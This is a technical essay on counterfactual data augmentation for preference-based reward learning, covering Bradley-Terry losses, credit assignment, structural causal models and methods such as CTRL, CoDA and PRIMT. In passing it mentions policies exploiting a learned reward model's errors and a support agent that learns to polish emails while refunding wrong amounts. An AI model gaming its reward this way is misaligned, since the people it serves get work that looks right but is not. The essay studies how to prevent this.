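# Counterfactual data augmentation for preference learning from agent trajectories

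## Why a preference between whole trajectories says little about single steps

Preference learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a language model that operates software tools, on comparisons in which someone picks the better of two records of its behaviour. The method suits tasks where people can recognise success but would struggle to write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. Counterfactual data augmentation adds artificial comparisons to the collected ones. It takes a recorded run, changes a step that caused the judgement, leaves the rest alone as far as possible, and pairs the changed run with the original. Ordinary comparisons rarely isolate a step in this way.

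### Trajectories, labels and reward models

A trajectory is the sequence of states (or observations, where the agent sees only part of the state) and actions in one run, written $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$. A preference label is a judgement that one of two trajectories is better, or that neither is. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The raters chose a clip, marked the two as equally good, or declared them incomparable, in which case the pair was excluded from the data. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and spent between half an hour and five hours on each experiment.

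The labels train a reward model, a learned function $\hat r(s,a)$ that scores states and actions so that preferred trajectories score higher in total. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can. What links scores to labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons, which turns a difference between two totals into a probability of preference:

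$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)} = \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the first total minus the second, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, and a 2-point lead gives 0.88. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who wins in the same way.

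Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels:

$$L = -\sum_{(\tau^1, \tau^2, \mu)} \Big[ \mu_1 \log P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\tau^2 \succ \tau^1) \Big]$$

The pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1, 0)$ if the rater preferred the first trajectory, $(0, 1)$ if the second, and $(1/2, 1/2)$ if neither.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. In place of the summed scores, the Bradley-Terry formula then takes

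$$\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen up to step $t$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, usually the one from which training starts, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the new policy near it. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on single responses from language models, not on runs with many actions. But the log-probability of a run's actions is a sum over those actions, so the expression keeps its form, and the argument that follows covers DPO as well.

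### The same push for every step

Suppose the rater prefers $\tau^1$. The loss for this pair is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$. Each step's reward enters $\Delta$ exactly once and with weight one, so the chain rule gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)} = 1 - P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) \quad \text{for every } t$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$, so gradient descent pushes the reward of every step in the preferred run up by the same amount, and pushes the reward of every step in the rejected run down by that amount. At the start of training, when the predicted probability is 0.5, the push is 0.5 whether a step decided the rater's preference, made no difference, or was a mistake the rater forgave.

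For example, a customer-support agent is handling a refund for a customer who is owed 40 dollars. A reviewer compares the two runs below and prefers run A.

| Step | Run A (preferred) | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the order | Read the refund policy |
| 2 | Read the refund policy | Find the order |
| 3 | Check the delivery date | Check the delivery date |
| 4 | Refund 40 dollars | Refund 400 dollars |
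| 5 | Send a friendly email: the refund is on its way | Send a curt email: the refund is on its way |

Anyone who knows what refunds are for can see that the refund amount decided the preference. But the reward model gets only one bit, the preference label, and the two runs differ in order, amount and wording. A reward model that gives 2 points for a refund of the right amount and nothing for anything else predicts the label with probability 0.88, at a loss of 0.13. A second model that gives 2 points for a friendly email and ignores the amount has the same probability and loss, so training on this pair can't distinguish between them, however long it continues.

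Many pairs together can show which steps make a trajectory better or worse. A reward model is a neural network that uses the same parameters for every step, so changing the score of one step also changes the scores of similar steps. If friendly emails appear about as often in rejected runs as in preferred ones, the increases and decreases in their score roughly cancel, while the score for wrong amounts keeps falling. Ordinary preference training therefore does learn about single steps by averaging over comparisons, but this depends on the comparisons varying in the right ways.

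The averaging can work poorly in practice. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models for simulated robot-arm tasks and found that standard Bradley-Terry training gave nearly the same reward to every step within a segment. In a task where the arm unplugs a peg, more than 40 per cent of steps had a true (normalised) reward below 0.05, but the learned rewards clustered around 0.4 to 0.5. The paper attributes this to the loss. Once the preferred segment leads, $1-P$ shrinks, which leaves little gradient to separate the rewards of its steps.

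Their remedy was to multiply each step's reward by a weight $w_t$, larger for steps that resemble an expert demonstration. The push on a step becomes $w_t(1-P)$, so it is no longer equal across steps. In the peg task, the divergence between the true and learned reward distributions fell from 4.46 to 0.48. With 100 labels, success at closing a box rose from 1.6 to 46.8 per cent. The weighted method had an expert demonstration, which plain preference training lacked, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better use of the labels. On a lever-pulling task, the plain method already succeeded 98 per cent of the time, so crude step rewards are sometimes good enough.

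There is also a theoretical result that cuts against too gloomy a reading. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from whole-run totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, and extended the result to Bradley-Terry preferences. For totals, with $n$ recorded runs of $H$ steps each, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most of the order of

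$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The important term is $C$, the coverage coefficient. It is the largest factor by which the policy under evaluation visits some state and action more often than the policy that gathered the data.

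If $C$ is modest, whole-run labels eventually suffice. But if no recorded run combined a 400-dollar refund with a friendly email, $C$ is infinite for a policy that does, and the guarantee no longer holds. The bound also grows polynomially with the number of steps, so going from 5 steps to 64, all else equal, multiplies it by about 46. It is an upper bound, so real tasks may be easier than it suggests. I would therefore attribute the difficulty to limited and lopsided data, which is typical of preference data for agents, rather than to an inherent limit of whole-run labels.

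### Labelling the steps, or shortening the runs

The direct solution is to collect judgements on single steps. A process reward model scores each step instead of the whole run, and in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on human labels for each line of a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. They compared it with an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether the final answer is right. An outcome model must infer where a wrong solution went wrong, and on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error somewhere, one more label of "wrong" adds little information. When they trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, with a large reward model replacing the human labellers, step labels gave better results at every data size. An earlier study of grade-school mathematics had found the two about equal in final performance,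 a difference that Lightman and colleagues attribute to the small scale of its supervision.

That took about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls step labels the gold standard for credit assignment (working out which step earned the result), but expensive because an expert or a formal verifier has to check every step of every run. Labeling is harder still for agents, whose runs typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models. The survey cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. When the only signal is the final result, a wrong tool call at turn 3 in a failed run gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

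Some researchers try to get step judgements without collecting step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that reasons about a solution and is rewarded only for predicting the outcome correctly. Its judgements of single steps can improve during training, provided that the validity of the steps determines the outcome and the prediction really depends on the reasoning. A process reward model is still a learned model, however it is trained. It can be biased or badly calibrated, and a policy can exploit its errors, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out.

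Using shorter clips is another way to narrow the search, since fewer steps could explain the preference. However, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories, despite the harder credit assignment, because summed reward is a poor model of how people judge short segments. Human labels on these segments follow regret more closely, meaning how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available. Shrinking the clip to a single frame does not help either. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons of short clips significantly more useful than comparisons of individual states, and nearly as quick to make.

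### A pair that differs in one step

Counterfactual augmentation still compares whole runs, but it changes what a run is compared with. For example, we can change the amount at step four of run A from 40 dollars to 400 and keep the other four steps, in which the agent finds the order, reads the policy, checks the date, and sends the friendly email. The email still fits because it does not name the amount. The result, A′, is a counterfactual trajectory, a version of a recorded run in which a chosen step has changed. The change is a label-reversing edit because run A beat run B, but A′ would lose to A.

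On the pair (A, A′), the earlier reward model that scores the amount still predicts the label with probability 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. The model that scores friendliness gives both runs the same total because both contain a friendly email, so it predicts the label with probability 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Training will change this second model to reduce its loss. If the model scores each step separately, the only change that can help is in how it scores the amount, because the shared steps add the same to both totals.

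From the first pair, the reward model could learn that something about run A was better than something about run B. From the second, it can learn that, with this order, policy and delivery date, refunding 40 dollars is better than refunding 400. This is narrower and leaves open whether customers prefer friendly emails. But the reward model had to learn it, and that might have taken a great many ordinary comparisons, particularly if the agent's careful runs also tend to be its polite ones.

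That last possibility is called causal confusion, which means learning to reward a feature that accompanies good behaviour but does not make it good. A support agent trained on such a reward would polish its emails but could keep refunding the wrong amounts. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) documented this failure in simulated robots.

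The idea of the edited pair came from language processing, where text classifiers are trained on minimally edited texts. For example, changing a few words of a film review can turn praise into complaint, so the classifier has to attend to those words. *iFlip* (2026), a method for generating such texts automatically, cites Kaushik and colleagues (2020) for this use. With *iFlip*, heavier editing flips the label more reliably but leaves a less minimal pair, and the same tradeoff arises with trajectories. In reinforcement learning, counterfactual data augmentation referred to recombining parts of recorded transitions. If two objects did not affect each other during a step, the motion of one can be combined with the motion of the other from a different recording to make a new transition that obeys the same physics. Preference learning takes the reversed label from language processing and the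 concern with what could really have happened from reinforcement learning. For example, *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to reverse the preference with minimal edits to robot trajectories.

In the refund case, a person can build A′ in a few seconds. Doing it for thousands of runs, without someone who already knows that the amount was what mattered, takes four operations. The first is to find the step that caused the judgement. The second is to make the smallest edit that will reverse the label. The third is to check that the label did reverse and that the edited run could have occurred. The fourth is to use the pair to train a reward model or to train a policy directly.

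## What a structural causal model adds, and what it needs to know

When we changed the refund in run A from 40 dollars to 400, we left the email at step 5 unchanged. That is correct only if the payment system pays out the larger amount. If it holds refunds above 100 dollars until a manager approves them, no refund is on its way, and the edited run could not have happened. So anyone who edits a step needs some idea of what would have followed. A structural causal model (SCM) makes that idea explicit with equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term.

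### Equations for the run and for the judgement

For an agent's environment, the equation is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_{t+1})$$

where $f$ is the mechanism by which the environment responds. The noise $u_{t+1}$ stands for everything that affects the next state but is missing from the record, such as a wet patch on a cup or a customer's mood. Another equation describes how the policy picks $a_t$. Once every noise term has a value, the equations determine the whole run.

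An intervention replaces one equation and keeps the others. To study a refund of 400 dollars, we replace the equation that determines the amount the agent picks at step 4 with the constant 400.

The preference label is one more variable with its own causes:

$$\ell = g(\tau^1, \tau^2, c, w)$$

Here $c$ describes the rater, including their expertise and what they are looking for, and $w$ is the noise in their judgement. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case without $c$, where the rater prefers $\tau^1$ whenever $\Delta + w > 0$. Because $w$ is drawn from the logistic distribution, this happens with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$.

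### The same run with a different action

Suppose a robot's grasp succeeds if force plus noise exceeds 1, with the noise uniform between 0 and 1. The robot used a force of 0.7 and the grasp succeeded. Would 0.5 have been enough? Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, set out computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard three-step procedure for answering such questions.

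1. **Abduction** infers the noise from what happened. At force 0.7, success requires noise above 0.3, so the noise in this run lay somewhere between 0.3 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. **Action** changes the force to 0.5 and leaves the rest of the model alone. Success now requires noise above 0.5.
3. **Prediction** computes the result with the inferred noise. The range from 0.3 to 1 has length 0.7, and the part above 0.5 has length 0.5. The grasp would have succeeded with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

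A fresh attempt at force 0.5 draws new noise from the whole range and succeeds with probability 0.5. This is the interventional probability, while 0.71 is the counterfactual one. They differ because the success at force 0.7 is evidence that conditions were good (perhaps the cup was dry), and the counterfactual keeps those conditions.

The gap matters for failed runs too. If a grasp at force 0.5 failed, the noise was at most 0.5, and force 0.7 would have succeeded only if the noise was above 0.3. The probability of that is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, but a re-run at force 0.7 succeeds with probability 0.7. Someone who re-runs the failed grasp with more force will therefore often attribute a success to the force when it was due to luck. Even a re-run with no edit can come out differently. If a grasp at force 0.7 succeeded, a re-run at the same force fails three times in ten, whereas the counterfactual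 with the force unchanged always returns the recorded success.

Fresh attempts are fine for training pairs if we only want to know how good a force is on average, since the robot will meet fresh noise in future. The choice between the two matters more for individual pairs. The table shows how often each result occurs when we compare force 0.7 with force 0.5.

| Result | Same noise in both runs | Fresh noise in each run |
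|---|---|---|
| Only force 0.7 succeeds | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Only force 0.5 succeeds | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both succeed or both fail | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The stronger grip leads by 0.20 in either column, but with fresh noise, 30 per cent of the pairs with a clear winner favour the weaker grip. A reward model will average these out, but it needs more pairs to do so. Keeping the noise the same avoids the problem, but requires knowing or inferring the noise. A simulator with a saved random seed can sometimes reproduce it directly, provided that the edited run uses its random numbers in the same order. This isn't possible with a physical robot or a live customer.

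### Who is judging

Preference data can also mislead through $c$, however well we understand the environment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat a prompt and two candidate responses as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the label as its outcome. In principle, each rater has an answer for every possible pair, but we observe the answer only for the pair they saw. Three assumptions together let us predict the missing answers from the observed ones:

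- Consistency: the recorded label is the rater's answer to the pair that they saw.
- Unconfoundedness: nothing unobserved influences both which pairs a rater sees and what that rater prefers.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Unconfoundedness fails easily when the same people write the prompts and judge the responses. Medical experts ask more specialised questions, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other readers do. A reward model trained on their labels may then overrate jargon for everyone else. The same could happen in customer support if the fraud team reviewed all the large refunds and preferred curt emails.

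Positivity can't be met in practice for whole texts, because no dataset contains every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead assume that a text affects the rater only through a smaller set of features, and require every combination of those features to have some chance of appearing. To test how much this requirement matters, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and instruction following. They set the true reward to one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, then varied the correlation between the two in the training data.

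As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples with the same correlation fell only slightly, from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. On examples where the features were negatively correlated, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. An ordinary held-out test set would not have shown most of this drop. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the problem isn't limited to artificially extreme data.

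A second experiment simulated two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, all three reward-model designs scored below 55 per cent on prompts of the other type. One design used adversarial training to remove information about the prompt type. This helped considerably when the groups' prompts overlapped a little, but could not make up for a complete lack of overlap.

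Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that researchers should collect preference data through targeted interventions that control the features of responses. Their experiments used single responses, but editing a trajectory is also an intervention of this kind, because it changes the refund amount and keeps the customer, the order and the email the same. The judge must also stay the same. If a human reviewer judged the original pair and a language model judges the edited one, $c$ has changed along with the amount, and we can no longer attribute a reversed label to the edit.

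### Learning the equations and recovering the noise

In the grasp example we knew $f$ and the distribution of the noise, but engineers rarely know either for a kitchen or a call centre. Reinforcement-learning researchers have found several ways to work without this knowledge, although they wanted extra transitions for training a policy rather than reversed preference labels.

CTRL, the method of Lu and colleagues, learns $f$ and the noise together. One neural network generates the next state from a state, an action and a noise value, and a second estimates those inputs from the next state. A third is trained to distinguish the first network's combinations of inputs and next state from the second's, and training continues until it can no longer do so reliably. To estimate what would have happened under a different action, CTRL feeds the recorded state, the new action and the estimated noise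 to the first network.

This works if we assume that, for any given state and action, the next state strictly increases (or strictly decreases) with the noise. For example, suppose a cart rolled further after a push than it does after 80 per cent of equally hard pushes. If distance increases with the noise, the noise was at its 80th percentile. The noise doesn't depend on the action, so after a harder push the cart would have rolled the 80th-percentile distance for pushes of that strength. With enough data, we can find that distance from recorded pushes of that strength. Lu and colleagues proved that every model satisfying the assumption gives this same answer, even though the data cannot uniquely determine $f$ or the noise distribution.

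The grasp example does not satisfy the assumption, because a result that is either success or failure can't strictly increase with continuous noise. This is why abduction gave us a range of noise values and prediction gave us a probability. Many events that decide a preference are also binary, such as whether a payment goes through.

Lu and colleagues tested CTRL on a noisy version of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, using 50 to 250 random trials of 20 steps each. Adding counterfactual transitions gave higher total reward than six comparison methods and than training on the original data alone, and the gains were clearest when there were few trials. They also applied it to hospital records of 15,656 patients with sepsis. A model estimated that the learned policy had a higher value than the physicians' decisions, but they acknowledge that only a real-world experiment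 could verify its effect.

*ACAMDA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later method from an overlapping team, also recovers which variables influence which over time. It does this because, according to the project summary, *Counterfactual-based Data Augmentation for Control*, differences between data sources, such as hospitals, break the invertibility that lets a network infer the noise from the next state. ACAMDA fits a separate network for each element of the next state. It did about as well as other leading model-based methods when the test conditions matched the training conditions, and clearly better in unseen conditions. It assumes that limited, non-expert data contain enough information to recover the causal structure.

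A third method changes expert demonstrations through an unobserved variable. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2023) infers this variable from an expert's recorded transition, combines it with a state and action from a larger pool of unlabelled data, and generates the next state. A policy trained on the original demonstrations then supplies the action that the expert would supposedly take there. Because the method also replaces the starting state and action, the result can be much further from the recorded run than our edited refund is, even though the paper presents the variable as a minimal edit to expert data.

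To identify the variable, the method (OILCA) needs an observed label, such as the type of disturbance in the environment. The variable's distribution must differ between labels, while the environment's mechanism stays the same. OILCA beat all six comparison methods on every task in two sets of simulated control problems. On a walking task, its average return was 377, compared with 167 for DWBC, the imitation method OILCA uses for its final training. Most of that gain therefore plausibly comes from the added data.

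The stand-in expert may still supply the wrong action. Sun and colleagues derived a bound in which the number of generated samples needed grows as $1/(1-2\kappa)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the stand-in's noise level, from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (random). Under this bound, a stand-in with $\kappa = 0.4$ needs 25 times as many samples as a perfect one.

### Swapping parts that do not affect each other

Sometimes we can avoid learning $f$. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) does this by recombining the recorded motions of separate objects, such as two billiard balls that are far apart. We don't have to infer the noise either, because each ball's recorded motion already includes its effect. $n$ recordings of $m$ independent parts give $n^m$ combinations, so 1,000 recordings of two separate balls yield up to a million transitions.

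Some combinations would place the balls in contact, so their method, CoDA, checks each new state and discards those in which the parts interact. CoDA assumes that the state is already divided into objects, that the noise terms of different objects are independent, and that some rule identifies when objects interact. In two tasks with a robot arm, Pitis and colleagues wrote the rule by hand, treating objects more than 10 centimetres apart as not interacting. Elsewhere they took it from the attention weights of a transformer trained to predict the next state.

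With 25,000 real transitions from a version of Pong, adding one swapped transition for each real one raised the mean success score from 13.2 to 43.8. Adding transitions from a learned model of the game raised it only to 18.5. With 250,000 real transitions, swapping raised the score by only about 7 points, from 78.2 to 85.0.

Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, found that the learned rule's attention weights failed to recover the right causal links in a simulated kitchen. Their method, CAIAC, determines only which objects the robot's action can affect. It estimates how much the prediction of each object's next state depends on the action, and swaps the objects for which this dependence is below a threshold.

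CAIAC therefore assumes that objects rarely affect one another except through the robot. This is reasonable for cupboards and light switches but wrong for billiards. CAIAC also omits CoDA's check on the new state, because the learned measure of influence may be unreliable in states unlike the training data. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small fraction of the new transitions may be impossible.

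The kitchen demonstrations covered only a few sequences of tasks, so some objects always appeared in the same combination, such as the light being on only when the microwave was open. This can cause causal confusion, here in the policy rather than in a reward model. The researchers tested the robot on each object with the others in random positions. Its success rate on the kettle was 81 per cent with CAIAC, 18 per cent with CoDA and 7 per cent without augmentation. On the microwave, the rates were 75, 7 and 1 per cent. All of the methods failed almost completely on the light switch and the hinged cabinet, possibly because no demonstration showed how to do these tasks from the robot's starting position. Swapping can add missing combinations of objects, but it can't add movements that nobody recorded.

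### Why data may not fix the counterfactual

In another model of the grasp, the noise has a different effect at each force. At force 0.7 the grasp succeeds if the noise is above 0.3, but at force 0.5 it succeeds if the noise is below 0.5, as if a weak grip worked better on soft cups and a strong grip on hard ones. The success rates are still 0.7 and 0.5, so no number of separate attempts at these forces can distinguish this model from the first one.

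But the counterfactual is different. After a success at force 0.7, the weaker grip would have worked only if the noise lay between 0.3 and 0.5, which has probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, compared with 0.71 in the first model. Any model with these two success rates puts this probability between 0.29 and 0.71, and choosing a number within that range requires an assumption about how the noise works.

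For results that fall into several categories, a common choice is the Gumbel-max model of Oberst and Sontag (2019), from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. It adds separate noise $g_k$ to the log-probability of each category and picks the highest total:

$$x = \arg\max_k \,(\log p_k + g_k)$$

If each $g_k$ comes from the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many random values, then the model selects each category with probability $p_k$. The model also rules out some odd switches between categories. If category $i$ scored higher than category $j$ in the recorded run, and the edit does not make $j$ more likely relative to $i$, then $i$ still scores higher than $j$ under the same noise. For the grasp, Gumbel-max gives 0.71. Gumbel-max is a sensible default, but it is still an assumption.

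The same ambiguity arises with language models, because they compute probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one) and other software draws the token from them. Suppose a support agent's email could be friendly, neutral or curt with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and it came out friendly. An edit to an earlier step then changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Whether the email would still have been friendly depends on how the software draws.

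| Method of drawing | Still friendly | Neutral | Curt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, same noise | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| One random number, options listed as friendly, neutral, curt | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One random number, options listed as curt, friendly, neutral | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Fresh draw | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In the middle two rows, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per option and picks the option whose interval contains a randomly drawn number. Reordering the options changes the counterfactual, even though all four methods produce the same emails on average.

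Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make this general point and adopt Gumbel-max for whole texts. They justify the choice by its simplicity and its long use in models of human decisions, but allow for other kinds of noise. Their algorithm samples noise values that would have led the original model to choose each token in an existing text, then reuses those values in an altered model. Keeping the noise fixed doesn't guarantee a small edit to the text. In experiments with GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, model alterations meant to be narrow had wider effects. For example, changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated continuations.

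Ravfogel and colleagues altered the model, whereas editing a trajectory alters the text that the model has already read. The same replay would work in principle, because both changes act through the token probabilities. But each noise value is tied to a numbered position in the text. If the edit adds a word to the start of an email, each later word in the original lines up with the noise value that belonged to the word after it, and the rest of the email may change just because of that shift. The replay also covers only the agent's own choices, so it can't recover the noise behind a customer's reply or a website's response.

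The more recent *Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates counterfactual versions of student writing and uses recovered noise to control how closely they follow the original. This could be useful for making minimal pairs even if we doubt that the replayed text is what the agent would have written.

### A fitted model, a graph or a prompt

Work on counterfactual augmentation invokes SCMs in three ways that support different claims. CTRL, ACAMDA and OILCA fit an SCM, learning its equations and estimating the noise. The fitted model can generate next states that nobody recorded. The accuracy of those states depends on how well the model fits and whether its assumption about noise holds. When the model generates many steps in a row, an error in one state carries over into the next.

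CoDA needs only a causal graph, which shows what affects what but not by how much. In the two robot-arm tasks, the 10-centimetre rule was enough to provide one. For the refund, a graph could show that the amount doesn't affect the delivery date, so we may keep the recorded date after the edit. But we couldn't use the graph to predict whether the payment system would hold 400 dollars for approval, because that depends on the equation. CoDA doesn't need the equation because it reuses recorded outcomes, which it can do only for parts that the swap doesn't affect.

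An SCM can also serve only as a prompt template, as in PRIMT, where a language model edits robot trajectories. This approach doesn't fit equations or recover noise, so CTRL's proof doesn't support the result. The language model's continuation may include the hold that payment systems often place on large refunds, or it may read fluently but have the money arrive at once.

Still, a reward model can learn from a pair without the exact outcome that the original noise would have produced, as long as the counterfactual run could have happened and its label is correct. In the refund example, looking up the payment system's approval limit would help ensure both more than carefully estimating the noise would.

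## Finding the step that caused the preference

Finding the step to edit requires a test of whether a step mattered, and usually also a low-compute way to choose which steps to test.

### The but-for test

A step is decisive if changing it alone would reverse the label. Lawyers similarly call an act a cause of some harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

For a preference, the result depends on what we compare the edited run with. Suppose we compare A′, the version of run A that refunds 400 dollars, with run B. Both refund ten times too much, but A′ still has the friendlier email, so the reviewer may still prefer it. To reverse the original label, we would have to make A's mistake worse than B's, perhaps by refunding 4,000 dollars. If we compare A′ with A instead, A′ clearly loses. But a version of A with an insulting email would also lose to A, even though the email did not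 decide the original preference. Comparing an edited run with its original therefore shows that a step can matter, but not that it caused the recorded label. This comparison is enough for a training pair, and Wang and colleagues use it in PRIMT.

Runs that simply succeed or fail need no opponent. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that later work on language-model agents has largely kept. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected. Then

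$$\Delta_t(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and step $t$ is decisive if $\Delta_t(\tau) = 1$. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

We also have to decide what happens after the corrected step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues correct the later actions too. Taken literally, this makes the earliest mistake decisive, even if it was harmless. If the agent misspells a name in an internal note at step 2 and wrongly refunds 400 dollars at step 4, correcting the spelling and everything after it produces a success. Their annotators avoided this by looking for the most severe mistakes. The alternatives are to keep the later steps as recorded, which may be impossible after a large change, or to let the agent continue from the corrected step.

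Testing every step of a 64-turn run in this last way takes 64 corrections and 64 re-runs. Most of the methods below try to avoid that by guessing which steps are worth testing.

### Keyframes in robot motion

PRIMT shortlists steps with three detectors that use only the recorded states and actions. Each detector joins the state and action at step $t$ into one vector, $x_t = [s_t, a_t]$, which for a robot arm includes the positions of the gripper and the object. The thresholds below are for MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

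**Near-zero velocity** picks out pauses, since robots often slow down when they finish part of a task, such as grasping a handle. It keeps step $t+1$ if

$$v_t = \lVert x_{t+1} - x_t \rVert_2 < \delta_v, \qquad \delta_v = 0.005$$

The appendix describes a smaller threshold as giving more keyframes, but by this formula it gives fewer.

**Smoothing residuals** pick out sudden movements by comparing each step with a moving average of its neighbours:

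$$e_t = \Big\lVert x_t - \frac{1}{2k+1} \sum_{j=-k}^{k} x_{t+j} \Big\rVert_2$$

With $k = 2$, the average covers five steps. If one coordinate has the values 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0 over those steps and the others are constant, the average at the middle step is 0.02 and the residual is 0.08. The detector keeps up to five steps with the largest residuals above 0.01.

**Change-point detection** divides the run into phases, such as reaching, grasping and pulling. It chooses $M$ boundaries $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_M$ to minimise

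$$\sum_{m=0}^{M} C(x_{\tau_m : \tau_{m+1}}) + \beta M, \qquad \beta = 20$$

where $C$ measures how much the steps within a phase differ from one another, typically as a sum of squared deviations. Another boundary is worthwhile only if it reduces the total of these differences by more than 20.

PRIMT combines the results and adds the first and last steps, which gives about 10 to 20 keyframes per MetaWorld run. The thresholds have to suit the kind of motion, so PRIMT raises $\delta_v$ to 0.065 for walking robots, which rarely stand still.

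These detectors find salient moments, which may not have caused the preference. They do not use the preference label, so they would pick the same steps if the rater had preferred the other run. In one of the paper's door-opening examples, a language model preferred the smoother of two successful runs because the other hesitated and drifted backwards. A velocity detector could plausibly catch that hesitation. In another example, the worse run put the gripper on the hinge side of the door instead of the handle. An arm can move smoothly to the wrong place, so this mistake might not produce a keyframe. PRIMT therefore gives the keyframes to a language model only as suggestions, and the model can choose other steps.

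### Importance weights and highlighted steps

A learned model can also estimate how important each step is. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, train a transformer to predict the next state from the run so far. They take the attention that the transformer gives to each step, averaged over its layers, as that step's importance $\alpha_t$. If $\hat G$ is the total reward that the reward model currently predicts for the run, each step gets a target reward

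$$r^{\text{target}}_t = \alpha_t \hat G$$

and training adds the squared difference between predicted and target rewards to the usual preference loss. With a predicted total of 10, for example, a step with weight 0.3 has a target of 3.

On MetaWorld, the method reached success rates of at least 80 per cent with as little as half the feedback that comparison methods needed. On average, it recovered 20 per cent more reward on MetaWorld and 15 per cent more on simulated control tasks such as walking. These results are good evidence that the weights help reward learning, but only indirect evidence that they identify the steps that caused a preference. Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps most useful for predicting what comes next are the ones people focus on when they judge a run.

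The weights come from predicting the robot's motion, so, like keyframes, they stay the same whichever run the rater prefers. They also can't mark a step as bad, because attention weights are never negative. Every step's target has the same sign as the run's total, even if the step is a mistake in a good run. An earlier version, *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022), matches the weights to a softmax of the rewards instead, which pushes important steps towards higher rewards even if they are mistakes.

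Verma and Metcalf contrast their approach with a 2023 method by Kim and colleagues, which does learn weights from preferences. It assumes that people judge by a weighted sum of rewards, and it uses a transformer to produce both the weights and the rewards. The weights therefore depend on the label, but a large weight on the email would still explain our first refund comparison just as well as a large weight on the amount would.

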